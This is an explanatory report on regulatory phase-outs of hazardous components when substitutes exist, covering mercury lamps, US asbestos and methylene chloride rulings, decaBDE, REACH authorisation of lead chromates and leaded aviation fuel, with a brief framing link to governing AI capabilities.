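# Phasing out hazardous components when substitutes exist: criteria, outcomes and their use for AI capabilities

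## What it means to phase out a hazardous component

A phase-out is a scheduled end to the use of something dangerous. A legislature, a regulator or sometimes an industry sets a date and gives makers and users a transition period, after which the dangerous thing may no longer come onto the market. Governments have used phase-outs for lead in petrol, ozone-depleting refrigerants and mercury in lamps. Part of the argument for these phase-outs is that a substitute can do the same job.

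### Hazard, component and function

Regulators distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause harm, whether or not anyone comes into contact with it. Risk also depends on how people come into contact with the thing in actual use. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the European Union's general law on consumer product safety, defines risk as the probability that a hazard causes harm, combined with the severity of that harm.

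Mercury is always a neurotoxin, but the mercury inside an unbroken lamp reaches nobody, so the risk to a person reading under the lamp is close to zero. When a recycling plant crushes the lamp, the hazard is the same but the risk is much higher. The UN Environment Programme's *Risk Reduction Tools for Chemicals Control* concludes from this distinction between hazard and risk that one country can rely on another's assessment of a chemical's hazards, because they are the same in every country, but that exposure may differ between countries.

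A hazardous component is a substance, part or feature that makes a product dangerous and that the maker might remove or replace. The Minamata Convention, the UN treaty on mercury adopted in 2013, covers products and product components with intentionally added mercury (Zoï Environment Network, 2024). After a component is phased out, the same kind of product usually stays on the market, as with lamps that no longer contain mercury.

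The function of a component is what it does for the user, described without naming the component. Tickner, Schifano and colleagues, in *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution*, distinguish three levels of function, which can be illustrated with the chlorinated solvents that workshops have used for cleaning metal parts. At the level of chemistry, the function is to dissolve grease, and the obvious replacement is another solvent, which may be just as toxic. At the level of end use, the function is to get grease off the part, which ultrasonic or water-based cleaning can also do. At the broadest level, the workshop needs a grease-free part, and a different way of cutting the metal may make cleaning unnecessary. Broader descriptions bring in more candidates but make them harder to compare, because the candidates then differ in cost, energy and materials as well as toxicity.

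A functional substitute is a different substance, design or practice that performs the same function well enough for the user. *Directive 2011/65/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), known as RoHS, restricts hazardous substances in electrical equipment and defines two further properties of substitutes. A substitute is available if suppliers can make and deliver it within a reasonable time compared with the time needed for the substance it replaces. Its reliability is the probability that equipment using it will perform a required function without failure under stated conditions for a stated period.

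### Bans, phase-outs, restrictions, withdrawals and recalls

A ban forbids something, but not necessarily in every case. UNEP counts bans with specific exemptions and bans on a single use as well as complete bans. A phase-out is a ban that takes effect on a schedule. A restriction limits who may use something, for what purpose, or under which conditions, and allows other uses to continue.

Withdrawal and recall concern individual products that already exist. Under the European Union's product safety law, a withdrawal is meant to stop a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall is meant to get back products that consumers already have.

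A phase-out need not involve either. The Minamata Convention sets dates after which the mercury lamps it covers may not be manufactured, imported or exported, but Inside Lighting (2023), a trade publication, reported that people may keep using existing and stockpiled lamps after those dates. The mercury therefore goes out of use slowly, as old lamps burn out, and waste handlers will still encounter it for years after production ends.

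Substitution is a separate idea, because a government can ban a chemical without considering what will replace it. The Government of Canada's *Examining opportunities to support the transition to safer chemicals in Canada* makes this distinction and uses "substitution" only where a less hazardous substance, or a technical or organisational change, delivers an equivalent function. This report is concerned with phase-outs that combine a ban taking effect on a set date with a judgement about the replacement.

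### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank the ways of dealing with a hazard. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health puts elimination first, which means changing the work so that the toxic chemical or sharp tool is no longer there. Substitution is next, for example printing with plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, leave the hazard in place but keep it away from people. Administrative controls change what people do, through training, job rotation or limits on access. Protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last.

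The ranking depends mainly on how much each measure relies on human behaviour. A respirator works only if the worker wears it correctly every time, and the effects of training fade unless supervisors reinforce it. Once a chemical has been removed from the building, no one has to keep up these precautions against it. The Government of Canada adds that controls on exposure may fail or shift the risk elsewhere.

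The hierarchy gives a reason to prefer replacement, but it does not show that replacement is worthwhile in a given case. A substitute has risks of its own, which NIOSH tells employers to compare with the original ones before they switch. Elimination and substitution are also simplest and cheapest while a process is being designed, and can be the hardest measures to adopt in an existing one. A phase-out nearly always comes late, after factories, fittings and habits have come to depend on the component.

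### The argument in five premises

The case for phasing out a hazardous component because a substitute exists comes down to five claims:

1. The hazard is serious enough that lesser controls will not do.
2. A substitute performs the function well enough.
3. The substitute is safer.
4. The cost of switching is acceptable.
5. Time or exemptions can take care of the uses that have no substitute.

Rejecting one of these claims usually leads to a different policy. If labels or ventilation reduce the risk enough, a ban is unnecessary. If nothing else performs the component's function, a ban may still be right, but its defenders must make the much harder case that people should give up that function.

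A good substitute does not justify phasing out a component that poses little hazard. Under Article 6(2) of the European Union's product safety regulation, the availability of less risky products is not a ground for considering a product dangerous. Otherwise, every safety improvement would make the previous model illegal. Later sections test each premise against real decisions.

### Mercury in fluorescent lamps

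Fluorescent lamps are a convenient first case because the law sets out most of the argument in so many words. RoHS forbids mercury in electrical equipment above 0.1% by weight of any uniform material, and then lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, exempt particular applications. Under Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's directive, an exemption must not weaken the protection that the EU's main chemicals law gives, and at least one of three conditions must hold:

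- eliminating or replacing the substance, through design changes or other materials and components, is scientifically or technically impracticable;
- the reliability of substitutes is not ensured;
- the total harm that substitution would do to the environment, health and consumer safety is likely to outweigh its total benefits to them.

The first two conditions correspond to the premise about performance, and the last to the premise about safety. The Commission must take the socioeconomic impact of substitution into account when it grants an exemption and sets its length, but a high price alone does not satisfy any of the three conditions. The rules also favour removal by default. For most equipment, an exemption lasts at most five years, and whoever wants to keep it has to apply for renewal.

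There is little dispute that mercury is hazardous. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2023), which covers the treaty talks, refers to a global scientific consensus that mercury causes brain damage, severe illnesses and birth defects. The need for a phase-out rather than weaker controls is less obvious, because each lamp contains so little mercury. The EU exemption allowed 2.5 milligrams in a small compact lamp and 3.5 in a common office tube. Regulators did try weaker controls, including these caps and the treaty's earliest lamp phase-out dates, in 2020, which applied mainly to lamps with a high mercury content. But fluorescent lamps need some mercury to work, and keeping it out of the environment depends on how millions of people handle broken and discarded lamps. The preamble to the EU's RoHS Directive follows the hierarchy of controls in stating that mercury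 in waste equipment is likely to pose risks, especially where treatment is poor, and that substitution is the most effective way to reduce them significantly.

The decision also depended on the substitute, though. The Commission exempted the lamps in 2010, when mercury was just as toxic as it is now, but the substitute changed afterwards.

Mercury in the lamp produces ultraviolet light, which a coating on the glass converts into visible light. A light-emitting diode (LED), a semiconductor that gives off light when current passes through it, does not need the ultraviolet light. It therefore replaces mercury at the level of end use, and no other chemical takes over mercury's function. In *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/284* (2022), on straight tubes, the European Commission concluded that sufficiently reliable mercury-free substitutes had become available and that substitution was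 practicable. In *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/276* (2022), on compact lamps, it found such substitutes "already widely available".

On safety, both directives find that the benefits of substitution clearly outweigh any negative impact, but neither gives figures. The finding is easy to believe because LEDs contain no mercury and use less power. CLASP, an energy-efficiency group that campaigned for the phase-out, reports in *Global Leaders Agree to Full Phase-Out of Fluorescent Lighting* that LEDs are on average 40% more energy efficient than fluorescents.

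Lower power use is also the main reason that replacing fluorescent lamps costs little. CLASP's *Farewell to Fluorescents* estimates that the treaty parties' 2023 decision will save US$1.13 trillion on electricity bills by 2050, but CLASP is a campaigner, and its estimate leaves out the price of new lamps and fittings. The evidence is better for compact lamps in the EU. The European Commission gave their makers twelve months' notice, the shortest the law allows, partly because separate energy-efficiency rules were already going to keep many of these lamps off the market from September 2021. The mercury decision therefore added little to a cost that makers had to bear anyway, which will be true of few other components.

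Regulators made exceptions for uses that LEDs did not yet cover. The European Union exempted various special-purpose lamps until 24 February 2025, and emergency lamps and lamps that emit mainly ultraviolet light until 24 February 2027. The treaty's dates for fluorescent lamps apply only to general lighting and electronic displays, so they exclude ultraviolet lamps used in tanning beds and in the industrial curing of glue and paint, according to the trade magazine Buildings. Countries can also ask for more time. Canada is allowing replacement lamps of one compact type until the end of 2027, according to the Minamata Convention's *Annex to Article 4* (2026).

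The table gives the main dates for general lighting. The EU dates come from the consolidated RoHS Directive and the treaty years from the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/3* (2025). The ballast regulates the current, and the T-number indicates a tube's diameter. Halophosphate is an older coating that gives less light per watt than triband, according to the Global Lighting Association (2025), an industry body.

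| Lamp type | EU exemption ended | Minamata phase-out year |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, up to 30 W, built-in ballast | 24 February 2023 | 2025 |
| Compact, up to 30 W, separate ballast | 24 February 2023 | 2026 |
| Compact, over 30 W | 24 February 2023 | 2026 |
| Straight triband tubes, T5 and T8 | 24 August 2023 | 2027 |
| Straight triband tubes, T2, T12 and long-life | 24 February 2023 | 2027 |
| Straight halophosphate tubes, T10 and T12 | 13 April 2012 | 2026 |

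Long-life compact lamps under 30 W kept their EU exemption until 24 August 2023, though the Minamata Convention had already phased out some high-mercury versions in 2020. The treaty's phase-out deadlines fall on the last day of the year, and the Hong Kong Government (2026) lists those for 2026 and 2027 as 31 December. The 2023 amendments, which completed the list of lamps, took effect on 25 April 2025, but one party opted out and some others are not bound until they ratify (Minamata Convention, *Adopted amendments to annexes A and B*).

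The EU phased out tubes and most compact lamps well over six years later than originally planned. Their exemptions were due to end in July 2016. Applications for renewal reached the Commission in December 2014 and January 2015, and under RoHS an exemption stays valid until the Commission decides. This rule was meant to give industry certainty, but it also meant that a slow decision extended the exemptions. The Commission decided in December 2021, and the notice period then kept the lamps on the market longer.

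*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same notion of risk, the probability and severity of harm, to advanced AI systems. Regulators asked whether mercury was hazardous enough to remove and whether something safer could do its job. One can ask the same questions about an AI capability, meaning a kind of task that an advanced AI system can perform to a stated standard.

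## When a hazard justifies a ban rather than lesser controls

The first premise of a phase-out is that the hazard is too serious for lesser controls, which is a claim about both the hazard and those controls. US judges have examined such claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) since a 1991 asbestos case. They have found fault with bans and, in 2026, with a failure to regulate.

### Unreasonable risk

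The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 allows the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". Section 6(a) lists the measures EPA can take, which include prohibiting manufacture, limiting particular uses, requiring warning labels, setting record-keeping and disposal rules, and ordering manufacturers to notify buyers and buy the chemical back.

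Under the original Act, a risk could be serious without being unreasonable. In its asbestos ruling, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit used a balancing test from product safety law. A regulation is justified under this test if the severity of the injury, multiplied by its likelihood, outweighs the harm the regulation does to manufacturers and consumers. Whether an exposure was unreasonable could therefore depend on whether the product had a cheap replacement.

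Even when a risk was unreasonable, EPA had to use "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. It also had to support its rule with substantial evidence, which is evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate after considering the whole record, including the evidence against the rule. The Fifth Circuit treats this test as stricter than the usual one for federal rules, under which a court asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily.

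### The 1989 asbestos ban

Asbestos is a natural fibre that resists fire and most solvents. Workers who breathe its dust can develop lung cancer, asbestosis (a scarring of the lungs) or mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining around them). EPA began work on a rule in 1979. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and EPA concluded that asbestos was a potential carcinogen at every level of exposure. In 1989 it banned most asbestos products in three stages:

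- from August 1990, floor materials, clothing, roofing felt, flat and corrugated sheet, pipeline wrap and any new use;
- from August 1993, most brakes and other friction products;
- from August 1996, the remaining automotive products, cement pipe and shingles, and coatings.

EPA set the order by how toxic it judged each product to be and how soon it expected adequate substitutes. Sellers had one more year at each stage to clear their stocks. EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, and would cost about $450–800 million, depending on the price of substitutes.

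EPA had considered labels, stricter workplace rules and leaving asbestos to other agencies. It rejected the last option because each agency could deal with only part of the problem. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) could protect workers, the consumer safety agency could protect consumers, and the mining regulator could act in mines and mills, but together they would still leave risks from installation, repair and wear. Although the ban failed on other grounds, the Fifth Circuit upheld EPA's decision to tackle asbestos as one problem across many industries and let it treat all types of asbestos as similarly dangerous.

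### Why the ban failed

EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation and one with no asbestos manufacture. It did not calculate how many lives weaker rules would save, or at what cost. It also refused to measure the ban's benefits against a workplace that used the dust controls already available. The five versions of the ban that EPA examined differed only in their dates.

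The estimate for brakes shows why a ban should be compared with lesser controls. EPA expected the ban on friction products to save about 102 lives after discounting. Its opponents argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure by as much as 90%. If they were right, and deaths fell in proportion to exposure, controls alone would save about 92 of those lives, and a ban would save only about ten more. The Fifth Circuit would have been inclined to leave that dispute to EPA's expertise, but it would not accept a ban for which EPA had never costed the alternatives.

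EPA answered that no level of exposure was free of risk. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. Banning almost any product would make the world somewhat safer, so some reduction in harm is not enough to justify a ban.

The court read the list in section 6(a) of the 1976 Act as running from the most burdensome measure to the least, and told EPA to start with the least burdensome. This reverses the hierarchy of controls, which ranks measures by how reliably they work, because the Act ranked them by the burden on the people who had to comply. The most reliable measure is often also the most burdensome, so in practice anyone who wanted the hazard removed had to prove that no lesser measure would be enough.

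The evidence on exposure was weak too. For some products, EPA had no direct measurements, so it used figures from similar activities, a method it adopted only after the public hearings had closed. These figures accounted for nearly 80% of the expected benefits of banning certain gaskets. EPA assumed that more than 50,000 workers handled those gaskets, although in 1984 it had counted 768 people in gasket removal and installation. Such errors make it harder to tell how much harm a ban would prevent, though they do not make asbestos any less hazardous.

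EPA probably weakened its own case by counting only the lives that the ban would save over thirteen years, even though asbestos disease takes decades to appear. It then relied on lives saved after that period to justify bans that, by its own figures, cost tens of millions of dollars per life saved. The Fifth Circuit told EPA to choose a longer period. The judges also objected that EPA had refused to weigh the toxicity of likely substitutes.

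The demand for a proper comparison was sound, but it slowed removal. EPA had already spent ten years on the rule and would now have had to estimate the costs of weaker measures for each product while people went on using asbestos. The judges were more permissive where nobody depended on a product. They held that EPA could ban asbestos products no longer produced in the United States, and uses not yet invented, if it followed the proper steps.

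### Uses without a substitute

EPA allowed some asbestos uses to continue, including in rocket engines and battery separators, because they had no substitute. It banned others that also had no substitute, reasoning that the ban would lead companies to develop cheap and adequate replacements. The Fifth Circuit agreed that bans can produce innovation and that a regulator may require technology that does not yet exist. But the Act required EPA to consider the availability of substitutes, and the judges concluded that EPA needed a stronger case to ban a product that had none.

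EPA thought its waiver clause solved this problem. If no substitute appeared in time, it could extend the deadline and companies could continue as before. The judges disagreed because the clause shifted the burden of proof from EPA, which had to show that a use was unreasonably risky, to companies, which would have to show that they deserved a waiver. EPA had also said it would grant waivers only in "very limited circumstances". The EU rules on mercury in lamps deliberately put the burden of seeking an exemption on industry, but the 1976 Act did not allow EPA to lighten its own burden in this way.

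### What Congress changed in 2016

American asbestos use later fell substantially without a general ban, but the ruling had made it difficult to ban anything under TSCA. In 2016 Congress amended the law through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which removed the duty to choose the least burdensome rule.

The amendments also separated two questions that the old balancing test had combined. EPA first evaluates a chemical's risk, without considering cost, under its "conditions of use", the circumstances in which people make, handle, use and dispose of it. In May 2026, for example, EPA found that 1,2-dichloroethane, an ingredient in making vinyl chloride, presented an unreasonable risk under 15 conditions of use, mainly to workers, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). After such a finding, EPA must write a rule to address the risk.

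EPA considers costs and substitutes only when it chooses the restriction. Under section 6(c)(2)(C), before EPA bans a use or sets the transition period, it must consider, as far as practicable, whether technically and economically feasible alternatives that are better for health or the environment will be reasonably available when the ban takes effect. The lack of a substitute therefore no longer makes a risk reasonable, but it may still be a reason for a weaker rule or a longer phase-out.

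Lawyers still disagree about how far the amendments went. A Tulane Law Review article, *Inhance Technologies v. EPA*, criticises a Fifth Circuit ruling on new uses of chemicals for giving too much weight to cost, when Congress had put unreasonable risk ahead of economic concerns. Chemical manufacturers emphasise the provision allowing EPA to regulate only as far as necessary to remove the unreasonable risk. According to Inside EPA's *Seeing High TSCA Bar, Industry Renews Call For Asbestos Rule Vacatur* (2025), they argued that EPA's new asbestos rule went further. If judges read "necessary" strictly, they may bring back part of the old duty to try lesser controls first.

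### The 2024 asbestos ban

EPA issued that rule in March 2024. It covers chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies are known to import into the United States. As Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, describes it, the rule bans chrysotile in:

- diaphragms for chlor-alkali plants, which make chlorine and caustic soda;
- sheet gaskets and other gaskets;
- brake blocks for oilfield equipment;
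- aftermarket brakes for vehicles.

The phase-out periods last from months to years, and the chlor-alkali phase-out was still under way in November 2026. The ban does not cover asbestos already in homes, schools and other buildings, which EPA is addressing separately, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization's *Major Industry Petitioners Withdraw Key Scientific Challenge in Asbestos Litigation* (2026).

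In 2025 EPA set out to reconsider the rule, but it abandoned the effort in July. By then chemical industry associations, the United Steelworkers and health groups had all challenged the rule. The industry associations argued that it went too far. The union objected that EPA had given interim protection to workers who make titanium dioxide but not to others who install and remove asbestos gaskets, and the health groups wanted the ban to cover more uses and types of fibre. The American Chemistry Council (2026) said in a court filing that it and its allies were also defending parts of the rule against the other challengers. Bloomberg Law's *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the industry group dropped its challenge to EPA's risk evaluation in May 2026 because the affected companies were already complying with a requirement of the rule.

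On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge for lack of standing. A party has standing only if it can show that the rule has injured it or is about to. Gelman explains that the industry associations had not proved which companies belonged to them when they filed their petitions. The union had described thousands of exposed workers without identifying one. The firefighters in the health coalition cited data showing they had twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the judges found their claim about the effect of this rule too speculative.

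The ban therefore remains in force, and it is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. But the judges expressly declined to discuss the merits, so the ruling is not evidence that EPA has met the objections raised in 1991.

### Methylene chloride

Two months earlier, on 15 September 2026, the same court had ruled on the merits of a different ban, on methylene chloride, and struck it down. This solvent, found in paint strippers and degreasers, harms the nervous system and the liver. NRDC's *Neighbors for Environmental Justice, et al. v. EPA, et al. (Methylene Chloride)*, a campaign group's account of an earlier lawsuit, also links it to cancers.

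In 2020 EPA evaluated 53 conditions of use and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them, as Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, recounts. The 2024 rule prohibited 40 of the 53 and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, compares its exposure limits with OSHA's:

| Exposure limit | EPA rule, 2024 | OSHA |
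|---|---|---|
| Average over eight hours | 2 parts per million | 25 parts per million |
| Short-term | 16 parts per million | 125 parts per million |

According to Jones, the judges objected that EPA had drawn one conclusion about the chemical as a whole. They read the law as requiring EPA to connect the evidence of unreasonable risk to each use it regulated, and to restrict that use only as far as necessary. They also rejected EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, because it lacked substantial evidence and conflicted with OSHA standards and past practice. Bergeson (2026) adds in *The East Fork Decision* that EPA may not dismiss information in the record without a robust justification.

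EPA's assumptions about protective equipment could affect many workplace bans. If the agency assumes that nobody wears it, it can estimate how dangerous the work is without that safeguard, but not how often the safeguard fails. Evidence of how many workers wear suitable respirators, and how well they wear them, would give a better estimate of the remaining risk. That estimate might still support a ban, especially for small firms with little supervision.

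Requiring findings on each use may change less than it appears to. EPA judged the uses one by one in 2020 and found grounds to regulate 47 of the 53. If EPA could support those findings again, it could still regulate those 47, though it could not necessarily prohibit 40.

EPA had also told the court in May 2025 that it was reconsidering two of its legal positions and would not defend them at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). The judges struck down both the rule and the risk determination behind it, so the prohibitions, phase-outs and exposure limits all lapsed.

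### A rule that was too weak

Decabromodiphenyl ether (decaBDE) is a flame retardant that manufacturers added to electronics, appliances, and parts for cars and aircraft. It stays in the environment for a long time, builds up in the food chain and is toxic in small quantities. Congress added section 6(h) to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 2016 to address chemicals of this kind. Under that section, EPA must reduce exposure to them "to the extent practicable" and need not carry out a risk evaluation first.

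EPA banned the manufacture, processing and distribution of decaBDE in 2021, with delayed dates for some industries, and revised the rule in 2024. It left most recycling of plastics containing decaBDE unregulated, along with waste disposal, many wastewater discharges and the use of contaminated sewage sludge as fertiliser. Environmental and consumer organisations and the Yurok Tribe challenged these gaps. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in their favour in *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

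EPA had argued that recycled articles and sludge contained little decaBDE. The Ninth Circuit held that low exposure can guide the choice of restriction under section 6(h) but cannot justify imposing none, because Congress had already decided that the chemical was hazardous enough to restrict. The decision to restrict therefore depends almost entirely on hazard, although EPA must still consider which measures are practicable.

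EPA's evidence on cost was no better than it had been for asbestos. To show that regulating the recycling of plastics containing decaBDE would be too expensive, it relied partly on the cost of testing children's products for lead and for phthalates, which are plastic softeners. It did not address evidence that one kind of X-ray test cost a tenth of its average figure for laboratory testing. Before deciding not to regulate, it considered only a complete ban on recycling these plastics, and not narrower limits for waste known to contain a lot of decaBDE, such as scrapped vehicles and electronics. EPA had also failed to estimate the cost of intermediate options before banning asbestos in 1989.

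EPA had also changed its position on other laws. It had once argued that other agencies' powers left too many gaps in the control of asbestos, but for decaBDE it relied on an existing waste law. The Ninth Circuit pointed out that this law did not cover decaBDE emissions from incinerators burning non-hazardous waste, or landfills for construction debris. The court told EPA to regulate these areas or properly justify its refusal. At the parties' request, it left the 2024 rule in force in the meantime, because striking it down would have removed existing protections.

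### The whole substance or each use

The methylene chloride ruling requires a separate finding for each use. One argument for judging a substance as a whole is that people can be exposed to it through several uses. A worker may handle the same solvent in two jobs and live near a factory that releases it. Each exposure may look acceptable by itself even though the total is not. NRDC criticised the 2020 evaluation of methylene chloride partly for leaving out releases to air, water and soil.

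The New York Attorney General (2025) filed a brief supporting EPA's methylene chloride rule, and in a later case the California Attorney General (2026) and other states defended EPA's decision to target the risk of trichloroethylene, another solvent, as a whole. A practical argument for banning a chemical outright is that, while it remains on sale for permitted uses, some of it may reach prohibited ones.

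The case for separate findings is that exposure varies widely between uses. A solvent inside a sealed industrial process poses much less risk than the same solvent in an open tin in a small bathroom. If EPA makes one finding for both, evidence about the bathroom can justify restrictions on the factory. The availability of substitutes also varies between uses. By 1989 car makers could fit new cars with asbestos-free brakes, while rocket engines still needed asbestos.

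Separate findings for each use are fair to the public only if EPA examines every use. In another lawsuit over TSCA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief United Steel ... Union v. EPA* argues that each use needs its own finding, but also that EPA may leave some uses out because evaluating them all is impractical and slow. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) reported that EPA was working on a rule that would let it exclude particular uses, as well as exposures it considers unlikely to create an unreasonable risk. If EPA excluded a use, it could not find that the use poses an unreasonable risk, and it would not count the use's contribution to people's total exposure.

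Whether to judge a substance as a whole or each use separately depends on how the substance behaves. DecaBDE from many products ends up in the same soil, water and food chain, so judging each product separately would miss much of the harm. Separate findings work better for methylene chloride where workers inhale it during one particular job, provided EPA adds up the exposures of people who do several such jobs.

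## When a substitute performs well enough

The second premise of a phase-out is that something else performs the component's function well enough. This was easy to judge for mercury lamps, because LEDs light a room as well as fluorescent tubes do. But most substitutes are worse in some respect. A paint may fade sooner, or a reactor may produce fewer neutrons. Regulators then have to decide which function matters, how much lost performance users should accept, and who has to supply the evidence.

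### Three levels of substitution

Tickner and colleagues distinguish three levels of function: chemistry, end use and service, which is the broadest. A substitute can fail at one level and succeed at another. Shop receipts are an example. Thermal receipt paper has often contained bisphenol A (BPA), which makes the print appear by transferring protons to a dye.

At the chemical level, the substitute has to be another proton donor. Bisphenol S works, but its structure is so similar to bisphenol A's that it may mimic oestrogen about as strongly. At the level of end use, the shop needs a legible printed receipt, which a different paper or printer could provide. At the level of service, the customer needs proof of purchase. An email would fail any test designed for chemicals, because it cannot develop a dye, but it gives most customers the proof they need. It doesn't work for customers without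 an email address, so a regulator that describes the function more broadly has to know more about the people who depend on it.

The broadest level also involves considering whether the function is needed at all. Tickner and colleagues cite evidence that antimicrobials such as triclosan are unnecessary in most hand soaps, because ordinary soap and water may work about as well. Flame retardants in baby products are a harder case, since manufacturers can meet some fire standards only by adding such chemicals. A regulator may have to change the standard before a barrier material or a naturally fire-resistant fabric can count as a substitute.

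Companies tend to start at the narrowest level. The EU's chemicals agency, ECHA, warns that the easiest substitutes are often drop-in replacements with similar chemical structures, which are not always much safer. Many small and medium-sized firms made this mistake with chlorinated solvents because they looked only for chemicals that cleaned equally well at a similar cost. Insisting on equal performance can therefore favour the chemicals most like the one regulators want to remove.

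### "Suitable" alternatives under REACH

REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, includes a list of substances that nobody may sell or use after a set date without authorisation from the European Commission. The Commission grants authorisation if the applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled. Otherwise, it may authorise a use only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. REACH does not define "suitable", so EU judges have had to work out much of what it means.

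The main case concerned two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, which manufacturers valued for bright, durable colour on steel bridges, cranes, warning signs and road markings. The pigments are carcinogenic and toxic to reproduction, and their use has required authorisation since May 2015. A supplier, DCC Maastricht, applied for six uses of each, and the European Commission authorised them with conditions in September 2016. Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2019. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the annulment on appeal in *Commission v Sweden* (2021).

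The Commission accepted that alternatives were on the market but considered that none performed as well. It argued that judging whether an alternative is technically feasible requires first deciding how much loss of performance is acceptable, and that this decision was its own to make. It said it had set the acceptable loss at zero. The judges replied that such a threshold would be unlawful, because a general rule against any loss of performance would add a condition that REACH does not contain and would probably prevent the replacement that the law is meant to encourage.

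The Commission was right that someone has to set a threshold, and the judges did not say where it should be. It will have to depend on the use, because a warning sign that becomes hard to read may get someone hurt, while a crane that needs repainting more often costs its owner money.

The General Court's ruling also changed whose needs count. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), officials had not previously considered whether suitable alternatives were available in general. They now have to ask whether an alternative:

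- is safer than the listed substance;
- works outside the laboratory and outside exceptional conditions;
- is technically and economically feasible in the EU;
- is available in practice, given production capacity and the legal requirements for selling it.

A product still in research and development does not qualify, even at an advanced stage. If an alternative passes these tests but is not feasible for the applicant or its customers, the Commission may grant an authorisation, provided the benefits outweigh the risk. The applicant must then submit a substitution plan that commits it to specified steps towards the alternative on a fixed timetable. A company with unusual equipment can therefore get more time, but it cannot use its own difficulty as proof that no substitute exists.

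### "Acceptable" alternatives

The European Commission's *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept* (2024) sets a different standard for uses so important to society that they may continue until an acceptable alternative appears. An alternative is acceptable if it is safer over its whole life cycle and provides "the level of performance that society can accept as sufficiently delivering the expected service". Assessors consider the whole market and society's needs, and an individual user's preference is not decisive.

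The older standard in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, is whether feasible alternatives are acceptable for health and the environment. The 2024 text also applies acceptability to performance, with an express instruction that assessors consider alternatives that perform less well, provided society can accept the loss.

In *The European Commission Issues Guidelines on Essential Uses* (National Law Review, 2024), lawyers read the definition more narrowly, suggesting that performance should be almost equivalent because society is rather demanding. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance, which lists lower-performing alternatives separately from those with similar performance. There would be no reason to list the lower-performing ones if only near-equivalents could qualify. The lawyers also observe that "acceptable" may be a less strict word than "suitable",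 which fits the text better.

The 2024 standard may make little practical difference for now. It has no legal effect until legislators write it into a particular law, and even then the European Commission does not intend to remove existing tests of technical and economic feasibility. The guidance also leaves open who decides what society can accept, so future laws would have to assign that decision to an agency, a committee or the Commission.

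Whether a substitute performs well enough also depends heavily on how officials describe the use. The guidance recommends a description narrow enough for an applicant to show that alternatives are lacking. There are many alternatives for "colouring steel", but there may be none for "colouring steel in this exact shade for twenty years outdoors". An applicant who writes the description can therefore bring back the requirement for equal performance without mentioning it.

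### Who must prove that an alternative exists

Under REACH, the applicant must prove that no alternative exists, and the Commission must check this. In the lead chromates case, the Commission objected that this standard was impossible to meet because new information can always upset a scientific assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the Commission does not need absolute certainty and may authorise a use when only negligible doubts remain after a detailed examination.

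The doubts about the pigments were larger. Two EU countries and Norway said they did not use lead chromates in yellow road paint, and one of the EU countries had banned that use twenty years earlier. This was strong evidence that road authorities could manage without the pigments, but it had little bearing on tubing for petrochemical plants. At least one participant in the public consultation said that, under certain conditions, alternatives were available for all the uses.

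The Commission nevertheless authorised the pigments for uses where only they performed well enough, and told users to send proof of that need by June 2017. The judges held that limiting the authorisation to those uses merely restated the law. The Commission had to establish that there were no alternatives before granting the authorisation, not collect the evidence afterwards.

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, EPA had to justify a ban, and a lack of evidence about substitutes weakened its case. An applicant usually knows its own process better than the regulator does, which is a reason to make it supply the evidence. But it has little incentive to look for rival products, so the public consultation matters too. EU law is stricter still about new products containing mercury. Makers may introduce one only if an assessment shows significant health or environmental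 benefits, no significant risks, and no practicable mercury-free way of getting those benefits. This rule is easier to enforce because nobody depends on the product yet.

The rule for pending applications can undo much of the effect of the burden of proof. DCC Maastricht had applied in time, so it could keep selling until the Commission decided. Annulling the authorisation revived that right and removed the annual limits of 2,100 tonnes of yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of red. The Court of Justice therefore kept the unlawful decision in effect until the Commission made a new one.

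### Leaded aviation gasoline

Aviation gasoline is the only transport fuel in the United States that still contains tetraethyl lead. The additive raises the fuel's octane rating, which keeps it from detonating prematurely and damaging the engine. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to UL Avgas* (2026) estimates that about 175,000 piston-engine aircraft are actively flying. They used about 180 million gallons of the standard leaded grade, 100LL, in 2023. That year, the EPA found that lead from these engines contributes to air pollution that may endanger public health.

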